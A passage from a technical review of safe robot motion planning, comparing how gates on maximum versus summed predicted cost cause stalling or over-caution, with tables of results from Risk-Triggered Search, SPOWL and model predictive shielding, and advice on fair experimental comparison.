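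Vague predictions are one cause of freezing, as in the example. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes how cautious predictions for everyone nearby can together block every possible movement. It adds that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone will walk, because a dense crowd may have no free path until someone makes room. People usually do, so one remedy is to predict how the people and the robot will avoid each other. The robot then relies on that cooperation and may hit someone who isn't looking. Changing the aggregation doesn't prevent freezing caused by the lack of a free path. A limit on the sum might let the robot through, but only by tolerating a step at which the model predicts a possible collision.

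*Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) counts a self-driving car that creeps across a junction as the same kind of failure as one that stops completely. It cites one study in which performance was already three times worse at 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots did not freeze completely until the density reached 0.55. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians will walk, marks the zone in which the robot might freeze, and steers around it, so that the robot takes a detour instead of getting stuck.

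*Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) proves that widening a safety margin can't make a robot's earliest possible arrival any earlier. Every plan that respects a wide margin also respects a narrow one, so widening the margin can only remove plans. From this, the paper concludes that a wider margin can't reduce the number of steps the robot actually takes. That doesn't follow, because a real planner often takes longer than the earliest possible arrival, and a wider margin can steer it away from a poor plan.

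### What Risk-Triggered Search lost and gained

Deng and colleagues' results include such a case. The table compares their original controller with Risk-Triggered Search, which adds the gate on the maximum. The last column, derived from the two before it, gives the share of runs that broke no rule but did not reach the goal in time. This is the closest measure of over-conservatism available from the results.

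| Task | Controller | Reached the goal | Reached it safely | Broke a rule | Safe but unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | Original | 93.5% | 75.5% | 21.5% | 3.0% |
| Two rooms | With search | 89.0% | 88.2% | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| Jointed arm | Original | 81.5% | 8.5% | 84.5% | 7.0% |
| Jointed arm | With search | 79.7% | 50.2% | 37.8% | 12.0% |
| Maze | Original | 57.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
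| Maze | With search | 80.7% | 77.3% | 8.6% | 14.1% |
| Moving a cube | Original | 99.8% | 97.5% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Moving a cube | With search | 99.0% | 97.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | Original | 85.8% | 75.6% | 16.5% | 7.9% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | With search | 84.6% | 75.7% | 15.4% | 8.9% |

Runs that stayed safe but did not finish became more common on every task. The share of runs that reached the goal fell on four of the five tasks but rose by almost 24 percentage points in the maze. There, every run of the original controller that avoided the walls reached the goal, and most runs that broke the rule did not, so avoiding the walls helped the robot arrive. In the two-room task, most of the original controller's violating runs still reached the goal, so preventing violations was more likely to reduce the number of runs that did.

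Part of that performance loss arises because the simulator lets a robot slide along a wall after hitting it. In a separate test with a stricter definition of arrival, the original controller reached the goal in 67.7% of two-room runs. When Deng and colleagues changed the simulator so that the robot stopped at its first contact, the figure fell to 39.0%. Risk-Triggered Search reached the goal in 54.0% of runs under either rule, because none of its successful runs touched a wall. Whether the gate lowers performance can therefore depend on whether the environment lets the robot keep moving after a collision.

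In the cube run described earlier, the gate rejected actions that the robot would never have carried out. The robot stood still and used up all 50 steps, while the original controller finished safely at step 29. Blurred camera images caused a similar failure in the two-room task by making the doorway hard to see. Searches that found no admissible plan rose from 25 to 217, and safe arrivals fell to 56.5%, below the original controller's 62.0% on the same images.

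### Why the smallest change is often to stop

The planner in Risk-Triggered Search looks for an admissible plan close to the one its controller proposed. This can hurt task performance because plain squared distance makes stopping the smallest change, as in the earlier example of a robot facing a wall.

The same thing happens in a milder form when the robot approaches at an angle. Split the proposed action into a part v that points into the wall and a part u that runs along it. If the robot instead moves along the wall by an amount w, the squared change is

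v² + (w − u)²

The robot can't avoid the first term, and the second is zero when w = u. The smallest change therefore removes the part of the velocity that points into the wall and keeps the rest. A robot heading 10 degrees away from straight at the wall keeps only 17% of its speed.

A robot that stops also tends to stay stopped. Its next camera image is almost the same as the last one, so the controller will probably propose the same blocked action again.

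The measure that Deng and colleagues use adds the squared difference in length between the two actions. With L for the length of the proposed action, the total is

v² + (w − u)² + (w − L)²

This is smallest when w is halfway between u and L, so the same robot now keeps 59% of its speed.

Deng and colleagues held the execution interval fixed and varied which of the two measures they used to guide the search and which they used to make the final choice. The table shows results for the maze, where stalling was most common. A stall here is a decision to stand still even though the planner had found an admissible plan.

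| Measure guiding the search | Measure making the final choice | Stalls per run | Safe arrivals | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | Squared distance | 2.13 | 72.1% | 7.6% |
| Squared distance | Movement-preserving | 0.73 | 75.8% | 9.1% |
| Movement-preserving | Movement-preserving | 0.72 | 76.8% | 6.5% |

Changing only the final choice cut stalls by about two thirds, and violations rose from 29 to 35 of the 384 runs. On the jointed arm, stalls fell from 0.48 to 0.19 per run and violations rose from 30.3% to 31.8%. In the two-room task, the robot already had no such stalls, and violations rose from 3.8% to 4.2%. A small rise in violations is plausible because a robot that keeps moving beside an obstacle has more chances to touch it than one that stands still, but each of these increases could be due to chance.

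When the new measure also guided the search, violations in the maze and on the arm fell below their original levels. One possible reason is that the search then sampled more plans that go around the obstacle, which left better options for the final choice. So preserving movement doesn't have to reduce safety, but it mainly helped in the maze. Safe arrivals on the other two tasks changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

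### Searching less often

Limiting how often the gate may intervene can also recover performance. In the maze, Deng and colleagues let the planner search at no more than half of its decisions. Safe arrivals rose from 75.8% to 83.9%, but violations also rose, from 9.1% to 15.9%.

In numbers of runs, the exchange looks like this:

| Search allowed | Safe arrivals | Violations | Safe but unfinished |
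|---|---|---|---|
| At every alarm | 291 | 35 | 58 |
| At half of the decisions | 322 | 61 | 1 |

The limit almost eliminated unfinished runs. The net effect was 57 fewer timeouts, 31 more safe arrivals and 26 more violations. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the robot making fewer cautious detours. The change may be worthwhile if a violation means a scuffed wall, but terrible if it means an injured person.

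Which decisions get the search also matters. With the same limit but searches at regular intervals, the robot arrived safely in 77.9% of runs and broke a rule in 21.4%. With searches at random moments, the figures were 72.7% and 26.3%. Saving the searches for predicted danger led to more safe arrivals and fewer runs with a broken rule than either alternative. Under such a limit, the robot still sometimes follows a plan after an alarm, so the gate no longer rules anything out. The main results for the two-room task and the arm also include a limit of this kind, set at four searches per run.

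### Thresholds that adapt during learning

A robot that is still learning behaves unsafely at first, so its networks predict high costs for almost everything. A fixed threshold then rejects nearly every plan, and the robot gets little of the experience that would make it safer.

Latyshev and colleagues observed this with their planner, SPOWL, which limits a discounted sum of predicted costs plus a learned estimate of the costs beyond its three-step horizon. When they used fixed thresholds, low ones almost stopped learning, and higher ones sharply increased violations. Performance began to improve only after the estimated costs had fallen below the threshold.

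Leaving out the long-term estimate sped up learning, but the planner then detected danger too late. It needed an extremely low threshold to stay safe, which greatly reduced its reward. A limit of 1 on the cost of each three-step plan would still have allowed about 70 violations in a 200-step episode.

SPOWL therefore sets a new cost threshold at every decision. It simulates several plans from a policy trained to keep costs low, then uses their average predicted cost as the threshold and their average predicted reward as a minimum for reward. The search keeps plans that meet both conditions, or uses the policy's own plans if no plan does. Before acting, SPOWL checks the planned action against the policy's action, and executes the planned one only if the learned estimates rate it at least as high in reward and no higher in cost.

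The table gives the average reward per episode after five million training steps, with the average cost in brackets. TD-MPC2 is a planner that ignores safety costs.

| Robot and task | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer | SPOWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals, easier | 27.5 (52.3) | 12.0 (10.3) | 26.9 (1.5) |
| Point robot, goals, harder | 27.4 (179.0) | 5.2 (0) | 13.7 (4.8) |
| Point robot, pushing | 20.8 (34.2) | 12.5 (7.3) | 18.7 (1.8) |
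| Point robot, buttons | 33.4 (103.3) | 0.1 (0.3) | 10.0 (5.4) |
| Car, goals | 34.8 (51.2) | 6.6 (0) | 31.3 (1.0) |
| Dog-like robot, goals | 27.9 (72.6) | 1.1 (0) | 19.0 (0.3) |
| Ant-like robot, goals | 61.0 (70.9) | 0.2 (0) | 38.9 (2.0) |

SafeDreamer had a lower cost than SPOWL on five of the seven tasks, but on three of those it earned almost no reward. SafeDreamer also sums its costs, so a planner can be far too cautious without using a maximum. SafeDreamer was at a disadvantage on the ant, because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and the ant's episodes can end sooner. As a result, it could not begin to collect data there.

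A planner that uses the maximum could set its threshold in the same way, from the average of the highest costs in the policy's plans. If those highest costs are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the threshold is 0.4. But if the robot is already in trouble and they are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the threshold rises to 0.9, and the gate admits plans that it would have rejected a moment earlier. An adaptive threshold only tests whether a plan is at least as safe as what the policy would do anyway, so the planner loses the fixed level of danger that made the maximum attractive. In SPOWL, the absolute standard comes from training the policy to aim for a long-term cost of at most 0.1. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may break rules before it has learned a good policy.

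### Backup plans that still pursue the task

When a gate rejects everything, how much performance the robot loses depends on the fallback. In model predictive shielding, the fallback is a simple backup policy, such as braking as hard as possible. Each time before the robot acts, the system simulates the learned policy's proposed action and checks whether the backup policy could still stop the robot safely afterward. If not, the backup policy takes over. This keeps the robot safe as long as the simulation is correct, but a robot that brakes in front of an obstacle may never get past it.

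*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) replaces the braking with a search. When the learned policy's action fails the check, a planner looks five steps ahead for the most rewarding sequence of actions in which the robot could still brake safely from every state. The planner adds a learned estimate of the reward beyond those five steps, so it can choose a detour that leads to the goal. The robot executes the first action in the sequence, or brakes as before if the planner finds none. The safety condition must still hold at every step, as with a gate on a maximum, so the better search improves performance without loosening the gate.

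The new method, planned recovery, earned a higher average return than plain braking on seven of the eight tasks with moving obstacles, and the same return on the eighth. In one of the seven, the goal lies inside two thick, rotating circular walls, each with a small opening. With one type of simulated robot, plain braking averaged a return of −0.9, and most of the trained robots never got past the first wall. Planned recovery averaged 13.0. In an easier version with a single thin wall, both methods averaged 11.6.

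Over the eight tasks with moving obstacles, the individual results average about 21 interventions per episode for the new method and 90 for plain braking. The paper's text gives 24.7 and 124.1, which don't match those results. Interventions became rarer because the policy also learned from the planner's recoveries. With plain braking, some policies headed more directly for the goal as training went on, and the system kept stopping them.

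Three other methods in the comparison had no shield and learned from limits or penalties on violations. None earned a positive return on any task with moving obstacles. Banerjee and colleagues explain that these methods quickly learned to avoid both the obstacles and the goal, so they were too cautious even without a shield.

In theory, planned recovery is no less safe than braking, but both guarantees require a perfect model of a world without chance events. With a learned model, the two would no longer be equally safe, because a robot that weaves between moving walls depends on many more correct predictions than one that has stopped in a safe place. Banerjee and colleagues' unoptimized code also took an average of 0.4 seconds per step to plan whenever the shield intervened, which is a long time for a robot near a moving obstacle.

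### Shorter horizons and more frequent replanning

A shorter horizon leaves fewer steps at which the gate can reject a plan. In the example of the two people, a planner that predicted only four steps ahead could approach the gap and pass through it, because the predicted gap never becomes too narrow within four steps. But a planner with a shorter horizon gets no warning of anything beyond it, including states from which no action can prevent a collision.

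Deng and colleagues compared two gate lengths on the cube task, replanning every ten steps in both cases. When the gate covered 25 steps, 97.6% of runs ended in a safe arrival, compared with 98.4% when it covered only the ten steps the robot would execute. On the pushing task, they lengthened the gate from 5 steps to the 15 the robot executed. Safe arrivals stayed at 82.8%, and violations fell only from 10.7% to 10.4%. These effects are small, and neither task tests a danger that builds up slowly. A more selective remedy, which Deng and colleagues suggest for future work, is to ignore the steps after the robot is due to reach its goal. That would have saved the cube run above, and it gives up safety only if the model mispredicts the arrival.

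Frequent replanning might seem to be the safer choice, because a new image corrects old errors. With the gate's horizon fixed and a search available at every alarm, the results were less simple:

| Steps executed before replanning | Two rooms | Jointed arm | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.5% | 38.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 71.3% | 39.3% | 75.8% |
| 10 | 86.8% | 46.8% | 77.3% |
| 15 | 87.8% | 48.7% | 72.4% |
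| 25 | 83.7% | 47.2% | 69.8% |

The figures are shares of runs that arrived safely. Replanning after every step gave the worst result on the arm and close to the worst in the two-room task. This may be partly because each new plan is another chance for a false alarm. In the two-room task, the detector wrongly flagged about 6% of the original controller's safe plans. A run of 50 steps has four checks if the robot replans every 15 steps, and 50 if it replans every step. If the errors were independent, a completely safe run would have a 22% chance of at least one false alarm with four checks and a 95% chance with 50. Successive plans overlap, so the real difference is probably smaller.

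On the pushing task, replanning every 5 steps instead of every 15 lowered safe arrivals from 82.8% to 78.9% and raised both violations and timeouts. But the forbidden zones in these tasks don't move. A robot working among people that took 15 steps without checking its surroundings could fail to detect someone who stepped into its path.

### How to compare the maximum and the sum fairly

None of this establishes that the maximum reduces task performance more than the sum does. To measure that, an experiment would have to change only the aggregation rule, keep the world model, danger signal, search and fallback fixed, and calibrate both rules' thresholds in the same way. No published experiment with a learned planner appears to have done this.

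Recovery-MPC, the comparison planner of Deng and colleagues, has the same trigger as Risk-Triggered Search but chooses the plan with the lowest summed risk. On the arm, both planners reached the goal safely in about half of the runs. Recovery-MPC broke a rule less often (22.0% of runs, compared with 37.8% for Risk-Triggered Search), but it also reached the goal less often (68.2%, compared with 79.7%). These differences may have little to do with the sum, because Recovery-MPC also ignores how far plans depart from the original when ranking them, has no gate on its final choice, and replans at different intervals.

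*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) trains robots on sequences of goals and normally constrains the lowest future safety margin. When a limit on discounted total cost replaced this constraint, the success rate on tasks with safety rules averaged only 4.6%. The cost also changed from a margin to a positive number that appears only after a violation, the same complication as in Yu and colleagues' drone experiment. *MDPO* (2026), a training method for dexterous manipulation, tested a limit on total cost and a limit at each step separately. The limit on total cost controlled the cost of whole episodes but allowed more cost per step, and neither limit alone balanced safety and performance as well as both together. Both experiments tested trained policies, not planners that compare candidate plans.

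*Beyond Waypoint Regression* varied only the aggregation inside a planner, but across possible traffic futures instead of time. Latyshev and colleagues compared the maximum with the average across several cost networks. Using the maximum to set training targets made the planner overestimate costs and perform worse. These results are evidence about pessimism in general, but not about how to combine costs across the steps of a plan.

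Comparing the two rules at the same threshold is unfair because the sum of non-negative costs is never smaller than the maximum. If both limits are 0.5, the sum will look more cautious. Multiplying the sum's limit by the number of steps reverses the bias. Over ten steps, the sum's limit becomes 5, and the maximum will look more cautious.

The bias appears even when the rules are equivalent. Suppose the danger in every ten-step plan is spread evenly across its steps, so the sum is always ten times the maximum. The two rules then rank plans in the same order, and a limit of 0.5 on the maximum allows the same plans as a limit of 5 on the sum. An experimenter who set both limits to 0.5 would find a large difference in performance and might attribute it to the aggregation rule.

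To compare the rules fairly, an experimenter can vary each rule's threshold from very strict to very loose and plot the share of safe arrivals against the violation rate. The two curves meet at the loose end, where the results match those of the planner without a gate, and at the strict end, where they match those of the fallback alone. Between those ends, the experimenter can compare the rules at the same violation rate. Measuring cost in centimetres instead of metres changes the thresholds but not the curves.

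The maze results show why comparing the two rules at one operating point each is not enough. Using the same gate on the maximum, Risk-Triggered Search produced 75.8% safe arrivals with 9.1% violations in one setting and 83.9% with 15.9% in another. The settings differed only in how often it could search. If the second pair of figures had come from a planner that used the sum, a reader might have concluded that the sum preserves more performance.

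The curves need many runs, because with 384 separate runs per rule and about 80% safe arrivals, a difference of less than six percentage points could easily be chance. Wang reduced this noise when comparing danger signals by giving every version of the planner the same random seed in each episode, which would also work here. The experimenter should also choose thresholds on one set of tasks and report results on another. If the curves then cross, neither rule is better in general, and the choice depends on how many violations the designer can accept.
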